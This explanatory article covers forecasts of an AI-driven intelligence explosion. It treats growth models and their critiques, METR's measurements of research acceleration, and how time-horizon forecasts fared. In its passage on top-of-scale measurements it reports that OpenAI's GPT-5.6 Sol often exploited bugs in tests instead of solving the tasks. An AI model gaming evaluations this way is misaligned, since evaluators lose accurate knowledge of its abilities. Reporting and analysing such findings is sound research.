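Some AI researchers expect that once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI, progress will accelerate sharply and break from its past trend. They base this on a growth model, estimates of its constants from past research, and recent measurements of how fast AI systems are improving. Nobody has yet observed such an acceleration, so researchers have no past cases to learn from, whereas a single patient with epilepsy can provide hundreds of seizures to study.

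### AI that improves AI

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would set off an "intelligence explosion". *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) makes the current case for taking this possibility seriously, using Good's term for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. The 22 co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and staff of OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers.

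In the proposed feedback loop, better AI systems act as a larger and faster research workforce that builds still better systems. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software (algorithms, code and training data) because a developer can put an improved system to work almost immediately, while better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

The AI workforce could be far larger than the thousands of researchers that leading developers employ. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one test, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens on tasks that take a person up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the true number could be about ten times higher or lower. The estimate applies only if AI systems reach expert level without costing more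 to run than they do now.

The model behind the claim comes from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, E is the research effort, and λ and β are constants. Doubling E multiplies the growth rate of A by 2^λ. New ideas get harder to find as A rises, so each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β if effort stays the same.

If AI systems do all the research, doubling the quality of the software doubles the effective workforce, so E is proportional to A. The equation then becomes

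dA/dt = cA^(1+ε), with ε = λ − β

where c is a constant. The 1960 population law had the same form, with an exponent of about 2. Growth runs to a finite-time singularity if ε is above zero, which is the same as saying that the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and below 1 it gradually slows. The claim therefore involves a critical value, r = 1, and a critical date that exists only if r is above it.

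Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39 and ε is 0.39. When A doubles, the larger workforce speeds progress up by a factor of 2.64, and the greater difficulty of finding new ideas slows it by a factor of 2.01. The growth rate therefore rises by 31%, and each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months. By then, progress that would take a year at today's pace takes about five weeks. All the doublings together take 19 months, which is when the model reaches its singularity.

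Chan and colleagues write that the model breaks down near the point where it predicts infinite progress, because researchers must solve some problems in sequence and computers can only run so fast. The 19 months start when AI does all of the research, which has not happened yet. They say the gains from automation are still below the level that would trigger an explosion, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

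### Where the estimate of r comes from

The values of λ and β come from Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, an article for the research group Epoch AI. To measure how progress increased with research effort, they used estimates of how quickly the computing needed to train a system to a given ability had fallen, and counted published papers as a measure of effort. r is 1 if software efficiency doubles whenever effort doubles, and 2 if it quadruples.

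They did this for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models, and found central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21. The other two intervals, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, include values at which progress would slow down instead of exploding. Chan and colleagues averaged the constants across the three areas.

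Counting papers is a crude way to measure research effort. Many language models use a technique called residual connections, which draws heavily on work in computer vision, so counting only papers on language misses part of the research that improved these models. Ho and Whitfill think that including such work might raise r. Chan and colleagues point to a bias in the other direction. Developers' computing power grew rapidly over the same years, and some software advances help only in very large systems, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have depended on more computing power.

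The λ of 1.40 is also suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress, whereas economists usually assume that λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work. Growth in computing power may explain part of the high estimate. When effort and software quality both grow at steady rates, the data determine only the ratio of λ to β, so ε is less certain than r. Keeping r at 1.39 but setting λ to 1 lowers ε to 0.28 and moves the singularity from 19 months to 26.

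Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that doesn't rely on papers. Since late 2022, OpenAI's spending on computing has grown about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Weighting computing at two-thirds, roughly its share of research spending, gives a combined input that grows 3.2-fold a year. They estimate that software efficiency grew threefold a year over the same period. This is slightly slower than the growth in input, so r is about 0.96, just below the critical value.

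The result depends heavily on that threefold figure. Chan and colleagues assume that efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, or grows about 6.3-fold a year. With that rate, Ho and Whitfill's calculation gives r = 1.6. Two published estimates of efficiency growth therefore put r on opposite sides of the critical point.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how uncertainty about r affects the date of the singularity. Fitting a probability curve to one published interval for r, 0.73 to 2.09, gives a 74% chance that r is above 1. In those cases, the median wait from full automation to the singularity is 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. The average wait is infinite because values of r barely above 1 give extremely long waits. The curve is only an illustration, and the results also depend on the accuracy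 of the interval.

### Why a hyperbola can fit and still fail

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) argues that a hyperbola may describe a long stretch of AI progress well and still fail before the date when it reaches infinity. The paper describes a 1985 model by Ray Solomonoff in which AI systems work on making computers faster, and so speed themselves up. If the first doubling of speed takes 24 months, the next takes 12, then 6, then 3. Because the intervals keep halving, the curve reaches infinity at month 48.

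Ord objects that a singularity needs infinitely many rounds of improvement in a finite time, which is possible only if the time per round shrinks towards zero. Suppose that no round in Solomonoff's example can take less than 3 months, because building and testing a new machine takes that long. Speed still follows the hyperbola exactly until month 45, by which time it has risen 16-fold. From then on it doubles every 3 months, so the machines are 32 times as fast at month 48 as at the start, and the singularity never happens. A forecaster at month 45 would have seen four doublings that fit the hyperbola exactly, just before growth stopped following it.

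No gain per round is large enough to make up for a minimum time per round. Ord calls the time per round the generation time and thinks developers are very unlikely to bring it close to zero. He expects progress in any explosion to grow at today's human-driven rate, then accelerate as AI shortens each round, then settle into a faster but steady exponential, and finally level off at some ceiling. The hyperbola would fit only the accelerating phase. That phase might be short but still cover an enormous range of capability, so Ord would call a model that predicted it successful.

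He also shows that acceleration alone is not evidence of a singularity. If an AI system's measured ability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the month after, and the monthly rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points, ability grows faster than any exponential but never becomes infinite in finite time. Researchers who assume that growth follows a power of A, as the standard model does, rule out this possibility before they look at the data.

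Whether progress is accelerating can depend on the scale used to measure it. Chess programs have improved in roughly a straight line on the Elo rating scale. But Elo is logarithmic in the odds of winning, so a program's odds against a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Both scales are valid, and AI researchers have not agreed on a natural scale for general ability.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind likewise note in *From AGI to ASI* that frictions in finite systems typically bend such growth into an S-shape long before the singularity. They write that nobody knows when these frictions will take effect for AI research, whose automation has only just begun. The hyperbola is therefore unreliable for predicting the date of the break, as it was for population, but a very large acceleration could still come first.

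### Compute, harder ideas and delay

The most serious objection to the estimate of r is that researchers need computing power, or compute, for experiments. A software explosion would multiply AI researchers quickly, while the number of chips grew slowly. If compute makes up two-thirds of the research input, as Ho and Whitfill estimate, then doubling the researchers alone raises the input by only 26%. Under their simplest formula for combining researchers and compute, this cuts every estimate of r to a third of its value.

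| Basis of the estimate | r | r if compute stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in three subfields | 1.2 to 1.9 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| OpenAI's inputs, efficiency growing 3-fold a year | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| OpenAI's inputs, efficiency growing 6.3-fold a year | 1.6 | 0.5 |

If these figures are right, no explosion would occur. The main question is whether researchers could make do with small experiments. Chan and colleagues cite limited data suggesting that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. But developers can already predict some results for large systems from very small ones, and a huge AI workforce might get better at this. Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed and say that more data are needed.

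The formula that economists use to combine inputs also matters. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* describes a version in which labour and compute are harder to substitute for each other. With the setting it discusses, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. Such a limit rules out a singularity, but not an explosion as Chan and colleagues define it, since a year of progress at today's pace would take 12 days.

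Ideas also get harder to find. Chan and colleagues note that in computer hardware, farming and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has taken many more researchers over time. The model already accounts for this through β, so it weakens the claim only if the difficulty of finding new ideas in AI starts to rise faster than it has so far. That must happen eventually, since physical limits will push r below 1. No one knows how much progress is possible before then.

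Ho and Whitfill add that the equation was built for economies in which research effort grows by a few percent a year. Applied to a sudden, very large increase in the number of AI researchers, it implies almost instant progress without limit, no matter how long each experiment takes.

The objection with the clearest mathematics is that improvements take time to deploy. An improved method doesn't enlarge the workforce until a developer has trained and deployed a system that uses it, and a large training run can take three months or more. Li and colleagues proved that adding any fixed delay to the model, however short, removes the singularity for every value of r. Growth is still extremely fast. With r = 1.39 and a delay of three months, the number of doublings achieved so far itself doubles about every six months. The proof assumes that every improvement is delayed, but developers can use some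 improvements, such as better tools for an existing system, within days. Li and colleagues do not claim that their result covers those.

### How soon anyone could tell

If AI research did start to run away, outsiders would want to know early. Li and colleagues worked out how early is possible under ideal conditions. In their version of the model, separate improvements arrive at random, and each raises A by the same percentage h. After every improvement the arrival rate rises by a factor of e^ℓ, where

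ℓ = ε ln(1 + h)

With improvements of 10% and ε = 0.39, ℓ is 0.037, so each improvement makes the next arrive about 4% faster on average.

An observer has to decide whether this is happening or whether improvements are arriving at a steady rate. After k improvements the two rates differ by a fraction of about kℓ. The evidence grows with the square of the difference, and adding up these squares over n improvements gives about ℓ²n³/3. The square root of this sum is the distance between the two explanations in standard deviations. An observer who accepts a 5% risk of each kind of mistake needs a distance of 2z, where z = 1.645. Solving for n gives

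n ≈ (12z²)^(1/3) ℓ^(−2/3)

Here (12z²)^(1/3) is 3.19 and ℓ^(−2/3) is 8.98, so the observer needs about 29 improvements. Li and colleagues' exact calculation gives 30, and the 30th arrives after 11.4 months on average. By then, improvements are arriving three times as fast as at the start. The run-up to the singularity lasts 17.0 months in this version, less than the 19 above because the smaller steps let progress accelerate within each doubling.

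| Size of each improvement | Improvements needed | Average months before the observer can tell | Average months left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 10.1 |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 5.6 |
| Doubling | 9 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Tenfold | 5 | 24.9 | 0.3 |

Explosive progress is much easier to detect when it comes as many small improvements rather than a few breakthroughs. If progress comes in doublings, an observer detects the explosion less than two months before the singularity, when progress is already more than ten times as fast as at the start.

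Unlike any real observer, this one knows when the process began, how fast improvements arrived at first and how strong the acceleration would be, and sees every improvement as it happens. Li and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that an observer who didn't know the initial rate would need about 1.6 times as many improvements. For 10% improvements that means about 46, which would take roughly 14 months to arrive, with three months left. If the observer doesn't know how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number of improvements is enough, because a weak enough acceleration looks like steady growth.

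The uncertainty in the forecast date shrinks only in proportion to the time left, because after every improvement the remaining process is a faster copy of the whole. If progress comes in doublings and the singularity is 12 months away on average, the 90% range runs from 6 to 20 months. With one month to go on average, it runs from two to seven weeks. The end dates that researchers fitted to stock market bubbles were similarly off by a third to a half of the time left, but part of that error came from not knowing the constants. The AI forecast has this range even when the constants are known exactly.

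Li and colleagues describe all these figures as numerical illustrations, not forecasts of AI development. The size of an "improvement" has no direct counterpart in real data, because a developer might release one large new system or announce fifty small changes for the same gain.

*A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) proposes a practical test in which operators log benchmark scores and resources such as power, then estimate the percentage by which the speed of improvement rises when capability rises by 1%. A value above 1 would suggest that runaway growth is possible. Ord argues that measurements over a finite stretch can't settle whether growth will reach a singularity without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, because the answer depends on the whole future relation between capability and speed. He would still count a value above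 1 as some evidence for an explosion.

### What developers and evaluators measured in late 2026

The most detailed measurement comes from METR, a California non-profit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that the company was probably improving its systems on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a multiple nearer 1.3 or 3.

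The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' systems, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier systems, or that Anthropic tunes its systems to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

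METR's rough guess is that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably influenced the speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

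Readers have to take METR's judgement largely on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping competitors. Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations. METR's judgement is independent of Anthropic, which did not pay for the work.

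Anthropic's own estimate was slightly lower. In the public version of its August report, the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version put the figure just below two and added that the company might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July systems was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

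Developers also report how much of their work they hand to AI. According to Chan and colleagues, Anthropic reported that AI completed 1% of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. Google reported using AI, to different degrees, in almost all work that involves coding, technical design or coming up with research ideas. According to Li and colleagues, OpenAI measured 3.1 workdays of running time by AI agents for every human workday in mid-August. Li and colleagues note that this figure doesn't estimate effective research effort or r. OpenAI's report mentioned that growth in computing power makes the figure harder to interpret and that people still had to steer the work. A company can also run its agents for longer without getting more useful research from them.

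These results measure different things. METR's figure of two describes one company's performance on tasks with clear answers, while the developers' reports describe how much they use AI. The figure of 1.4 across all developers is at least consistent with some companies accelerating more than others.

None of them shows that r is above 1. The benchmark comparison covers two periods, so it can show that the rate of progress rose but not that it is still rising, as the model requires. Partial automation can also produce a one-time gain. If AI takes over half the research work and then stops improving at it, progress speeds up and settles at a faster steady pace. Chan and colleagues borrow a stricter test from economists, which is whether AI can keep accelerating progress with no growth in human staff or computing power. No company has shown this, since all of them are still adding computers.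 Chan and colleagues also leave open exactly what would count as the start of an explosion.

Some readers took METR's assessment as a much stronger sign. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wrote on 9 November that a naive extrapolation put full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, less than a year away. He acknowledged that the estimates could be wrong or that bottlenecks could appear. His extrapolation has a date, unlike the general claim that progress will run away after full automation, so it can be checked by November 2027.

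## Forecasts of turning points in AI progress

Nobody can check Mowshowitz's extrapolation until November 2027, but many earlier forecasts that AI progress would speed up or slow down have already reached their target dates. Forecasters have mostly scored them with a single measure, the task time horizon, so the results depend on how well that measure tracks AI progress.

### What the time horizon measures

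A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The measure comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a METR paper. METR pays skilled professionals to do software tasks and takes an average of the times of those who succeed. It then runs the AI model several times on each task and fits the curve

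p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a person time t. The horizon is h, since p is 0.5 when t equals h, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and succeeded 80% of the time at tasks of 25 minutes. Those two figures make β about 0.8, which gives GPT-5 a 26% chance at a task that takes a person eight hours.

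The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long the AI works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* adds that, unlike most jobs, its tasks are self-contained and have answers a program can check. The people METR times also don't know the project, so they work more like new hires than experienced staff.

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model in early 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of just under an hour. They forecast that if the trend continued and carried over to real work, within five years AI could automate many software tasks that take people a month. Assuming 167 working hours in a month, their trend reaches a horizon of one month in mid-2029.

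The forecast has been too cautious so far. The 2025 trend gives a task length of about eight hours for late 2026. In November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that these measurements put recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at about 40 hours, a working week, with a doubling every 3.6 months. If that pace holds, models will reach month-long tasks in mid-2027, two years ahead of the 2025 trend.

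### Trouble at the top of the scale

The high readings are much less certain than the early ones, because METR has few tasks that take people more than a day. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes an enlarged suite of 228 tasks, 31 of which were estimated to take people eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. In a progress report the next month, METR (2026) described the new suite as nearly saturated.

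METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. In a note on its assumptions, METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate by 40%. From May, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable. In June it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which often exploited bugs in the tests instead of solving the tasks. METR (2026) reported that the result depended heavily on how it treated those attempts.

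*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in human completion times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, but one plausible kind of error changed the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The choice of tasks affects the doubling time more. When METR enlarged its task suite, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89.

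Horizons can differ greatly for other kinds of work. METR (2026) reported, as a limitation of the measure, that they were similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight.

### Claims that progress had stalled

In November 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model had improved less over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had over GPT-3. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Many commentators took these reports as a sign that AI progress as a whole had stalled.

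The broad claim was wrong. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) reports that the horizon's doubling time fell from about 185 days in 2024 to about 135 in 2025, so progress had sped up. Much of the gain came from a newer technique that trains models to reason at length before answering. Sutskever's narrower claim is harder to score because it could be true even though overall progress sped up, and he didn't specify a measurement or a date that would have counted against it.

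Ge, Bastani and Bastani made a more precise case for a slowdown in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (9 February 2026). They fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models released between 2019 and November 2025. An S-curve grows almost exponentially at first, then bends at an inflection point and levels off. Their fitted inflection point was 6 June 2025, eight months before the paper, which suggested that the levelling off had begun.

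The preprint does not give the S-curve's ceiling, but a rough refit to the same time horizons puts it at about 3.5 hours. METR had already published a higher estimate, 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, in December 2025, but the data used to fit the curve ended one model earlier. Eleven days after the preprint's date, METR added Opus 4.6, with a time horizon more than three times that ceiling.

Ge and colleagues also fitted a second model, which multiplies an S-curve for basic ability by another for reasoning. It put the inflection in basic ability at 21 November 2024, which fits Sutskever's claim, and the one in reasoning at 6 June 2026. Its projection matched METR's exponential until about 3 July 2026 and then flattened. METR's seven-month trend gives a time horizon of roughly five hours for that date, so both curves were well below the measured horizons before they diverged.

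The S-curve seemed to fit much better than the exponential, with an average squared error of 27 compared with 340. The typical miss was therefore about 5 minutes for the S-curve and 18 minutes for the exponential. But older models had horizons of seconds or a few minutes, so a curve can miss them by a large factor and add little to the average error. The refitted S-curve gives GPT-4 a horizon of about 20 seconds, whereas METR measured about five minutes. METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a tenfold miss the same weight for an old model as for a new one.

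The bend therefore depended on the last few models, released between April and November 2025. METR had explained that it did not fit S-curves because, when the data cover only the early part of the curve, small changes in them can move the ceiling enormously. *AGI Progress Journal* (2026), an individual's blog, fitted an S-curve after the Opus 4.6 result came out and got a ceiling of about 17 days, or roughly 400 hours. The two fits used different methods, but a few extra models had helped raise the ceiling more than a hundredfold.

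Ge and colleagues said they wanted to show that exponential forecasts are fragile, not to make a rigorous forecast of their own. They were right about the fragility, since METR's 2025 trend also failed, though it was too low rather than too high. They also acknowledged that they had tested their curves only on the data used to fit them. Their point that each new technique eventually stops producing gains is reasonable, and progress may still level off one day, but no measurements up to November 2026 suggest that this has begun. OpenAI's own tests support this. *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark and 99.9% on a set of abstract puzzles. Because scores can't exceed 100%, these benchmarks will soon plateau even if the models keep improving.

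### Forecasts for the end of 2026

Several people predicted what the horizon would be at the end of 2026. Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, published her forecast on 14 January, when the best measured horizon was about five hours. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of less than 15 hours and a 20% chance of more than 40. Seven weeks later, after the Opus 4.6 result, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) raised her guess to more than 100 hours, if the horizon could still be measured.

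*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were doubling every 3.5 months, or growing about tenfold a year. It also included a slowdown scenario in which the doubling time would return to seven months by the end of 2026.

| Forecast | Published | Horizon expected in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S-curve of Ge and colleagues (refitted) | February 2026 | About 3.5 hours |
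| Seven-month doubling, Kwa and colleagues | March 2025 | About 8 hours |
| Cotra, first forecast | January 2026 | 24 hours |
| Tenfold a year, from Opus 4.5 | Early 2026 | About 50 hours |
| *AGI Progress Journal*, slower fit | Early 2026 | 53 hours |
| Cotra, revised forecast | March 2026 | More than 100 hours |
| *AGI Progress Journal*, faster fit | Early 2026 | 283 hours |

The measured figure was about 40 hours in November. The forecasts that assumed the recent pace would continue came closest. Cotra's first forecast was too low, but it was closer than her revised forecast, which she made after a single result with a very wide interval. The doubling time has not returned to seven months.

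These scores are rough. METR made the November measurements with a new suite, while the forecasters had the old one in mind. According to Faisal, most of the new suite's human times are estimates. A model released after METR's tests may also have a longer horizon. If the 40-hour figure were off by a factor of two, a different forecast would look best, but the S-curve and the seven-month trend would still be inaccurate.

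### AI 2027 and ever-faster doubling

The best-known forecast of a speed-up is *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, which former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo leads. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027 and progress then accelerates sharply. Some of its authors expected this to happen later, so the scenario is one possible path rather than their average forecast. It still contains dated numbers that people can check.

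The group relied heavily on METR's measure. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the group called it the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI. The group expected each doubling of the horizon to take less time than the last, as in hyperbolic growth.

The scenario did badly in its first checks. In August 2025, commenters in a forum thread, *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), compared its forecasts with GPT-5's results. The scenario's faster-than-exponential line had AI completing four-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2025. GPT-5 reached that success rate on 25-minute tasks. The scenario also had AI solving 85% of the problems in SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs, by the end of August. The best score was 75%, up from about 64% when the scenario came out, so the gain was about half as large as forecast.

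In February 2026 the AI Futures Project, which published the AI 2027 scenario, estimated that the measurable quantities in the scenario had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace during 2025. By then it had also released a new forecasting model, which put the full automation of coding several years later than its earlier model had.

By November 2026 opinions on the scenario had split. Mowshowitz judged from METR's finding of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic that events were several months ahead of it. Two weeks later, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the author and investor Ramez Naam used data that OpenAI and Google had published about their own staff's use of AI. He calculated that the scenario overstated the 80% horizon on real work by a factor of more than 110 at both companies. Faisal puts the real-work horizons at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes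 at OpenAI.

Mowshowitz and Naam can both be right because Mowshowitz scored how fast AI capabilities were improving, while Naam scored how long a task AI can reliably finish inside a company. Naam's comparison is a strict test of the scenario, whose time horizons extended a trend in tidy, checkable tasks. METR had always cautioned that its results would not carry over directly to messier work. But the gap still counts against the scenario, because its conclusion depends on AI doing real research. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found a similar gap at Epoch AI, where none of six models met the standard the organisation expects of its employees.

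The evidence is mixed on whether the horizon itself grows faster than exponentially. In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues found that a hyperbola fitted their data much worse than an exponential. Later data seemed to fit faster-than-exponential growth better, since the doubling time was 196 days over the whole period from 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Ever-shorter doubling times would produce that pattern, but so would a single switch to a faster exponential. An April 2026 article in the newsletter Understanding AI said it was unclear whether the apparent speed-up of the previous few months was real or a statistical artefact.

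The November doubling time of 3.6 months (about 110 days) favours the single switch. If doublings had kept getting shorter, it should have been below 89 days. The two numbers come from different suites, so this is moderate evidence at best. METR's separate finding of acceleration at Anthropic is based on an index of many benchmarks, so the two measures need not agree.

Greenblatt had also considered the possibility that very fast progress in 2025 would bring an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5 fell well short, and he concluded that progress in 2025 had been about 50% faster than the historical trend, with no very large jump. METR first measured a horizon above eight hours about six months later, so the date he had considered was only slightly early.

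The scenario's boldest forecast has not yet resolved. Naam notes that influential forecasts have AI completing tasks in 2027 that take people years. Going from 40-hour tasks to tasks of one working year (2,000 hours) requires 5.6 doublings. At the current pace, AI would reach that length in mid-2028, and with only 50% reliability.

### Sudden jumps in single skills

Forecasters also disagree about whether individual skills appear without warning. In 2022 a team led by Jason Wei, then at Google, described "emergent abilities" that larger models have but small ones lack, and that nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the small models. In several kinds of arithmetic, for example, accuracy stayed near zero as models grew and then rose steeply.

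Three Stanford researchers, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, replied in 2023 that the scoring usually created the jump. Suppose a model gets a mark for a ten-digit answer only if every digit is right. It scores 0.1% if it gets each digit right 50% of the time, 11% at 80%, and 60% at 95%. The skill improves smoothly, but the score seems to jump. Schaeffer and colleagues found that most of the claimed jumps in a large collection of tests came from two all-or-nothing scoring rules.

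Their reply explains the jumps, but the jumps still matter because a sum with one wrong digit is still wrong. The time horizon also depends on getting every step right. A model that completes each step of a task with 99% reliability has an even chance of finishing 69 steps, and at 99.5% it has an even chance of finishing 138, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Ord's chess example showed that the choice of scale can determine whether progress is accelerating, and Lewis (2026) raises the same objection in *General capability* to claims that a model was a big leap.

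If the underlying skill improves smoothly, it should be possible to predict a jump before training ends. Before GPT-4 finished training, OpenAI recorded a prediction of its score on a set of programming problems, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. The prediction was accurate for most of the problems. But on a reasoning test where larger models had done worse than smaller ones, GPT-4 reversed the trend.

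Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing let small models attempt each problem up to 100,000 times, enough to detect a success rate of one in 10,000. They used the trend in these rates to predict a larger model's score on a programming test before training it, and reported an error of 0.05%. The larger model was still small by current standards, and for some skills the researchers found accelerating growth that their formula could not fit.

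Longer-range forecasts have done worse. *Think Fast* used data from 2019 to April 2026 to study how well models solve problems without writing out any working. Its median forecast was that the time horizon for such problems could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by 2030. Later in 2026 the researchers tested GPT-6 Astra on the same tasks and, in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, gave a rough estimate of 15 to 40 minutes, within a range of 8 minutes to an hour. Even 8 minutes would pass the 2028 mark more than a year early, and the UK's AI Security Institute estimated 30 minutes on mathematics alone. The previous seven years of data had shown no sign of such a large increase within months.

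Judgement may be the next skill to appear suddenly. METR asked models to design new tests of AI that its staff could use, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff considered none of the designs useful. But the article also reports that METR rated every model "clearly below the bar" a year earlier and now rates Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". A forecaster who counted only useful designs would see no progress until a model produced one.

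### Who grades the forecasts

The forecasters graded most of these predictions themselves. Cotra, Greenblatt, the AI Futures Project and the *Think Fast* researchers all reported that they had missed. That is more candid than the Financial Bubble Experiment's press release, but these cases don't give a hit rate because, as with the scattered bubble forecasts, nobody has a full list of the predictions.

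METR's choices of models and tasks also affect the scores. It tells readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the most capable models, and it has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. It has also changed the tasks in its suite twice since the first forecasts.

Some forecasts have no scoring rule. The claims of late 2024 included no measure, and *AI 2027* has received at least three incompatible grades. Mowshowitz's extrapolation has a date but may still be hard to score. AI already does part of the work of building its successors, so people could disagree in November 2027 about whether the remaining human share is small enough for the forecast to count as correct.
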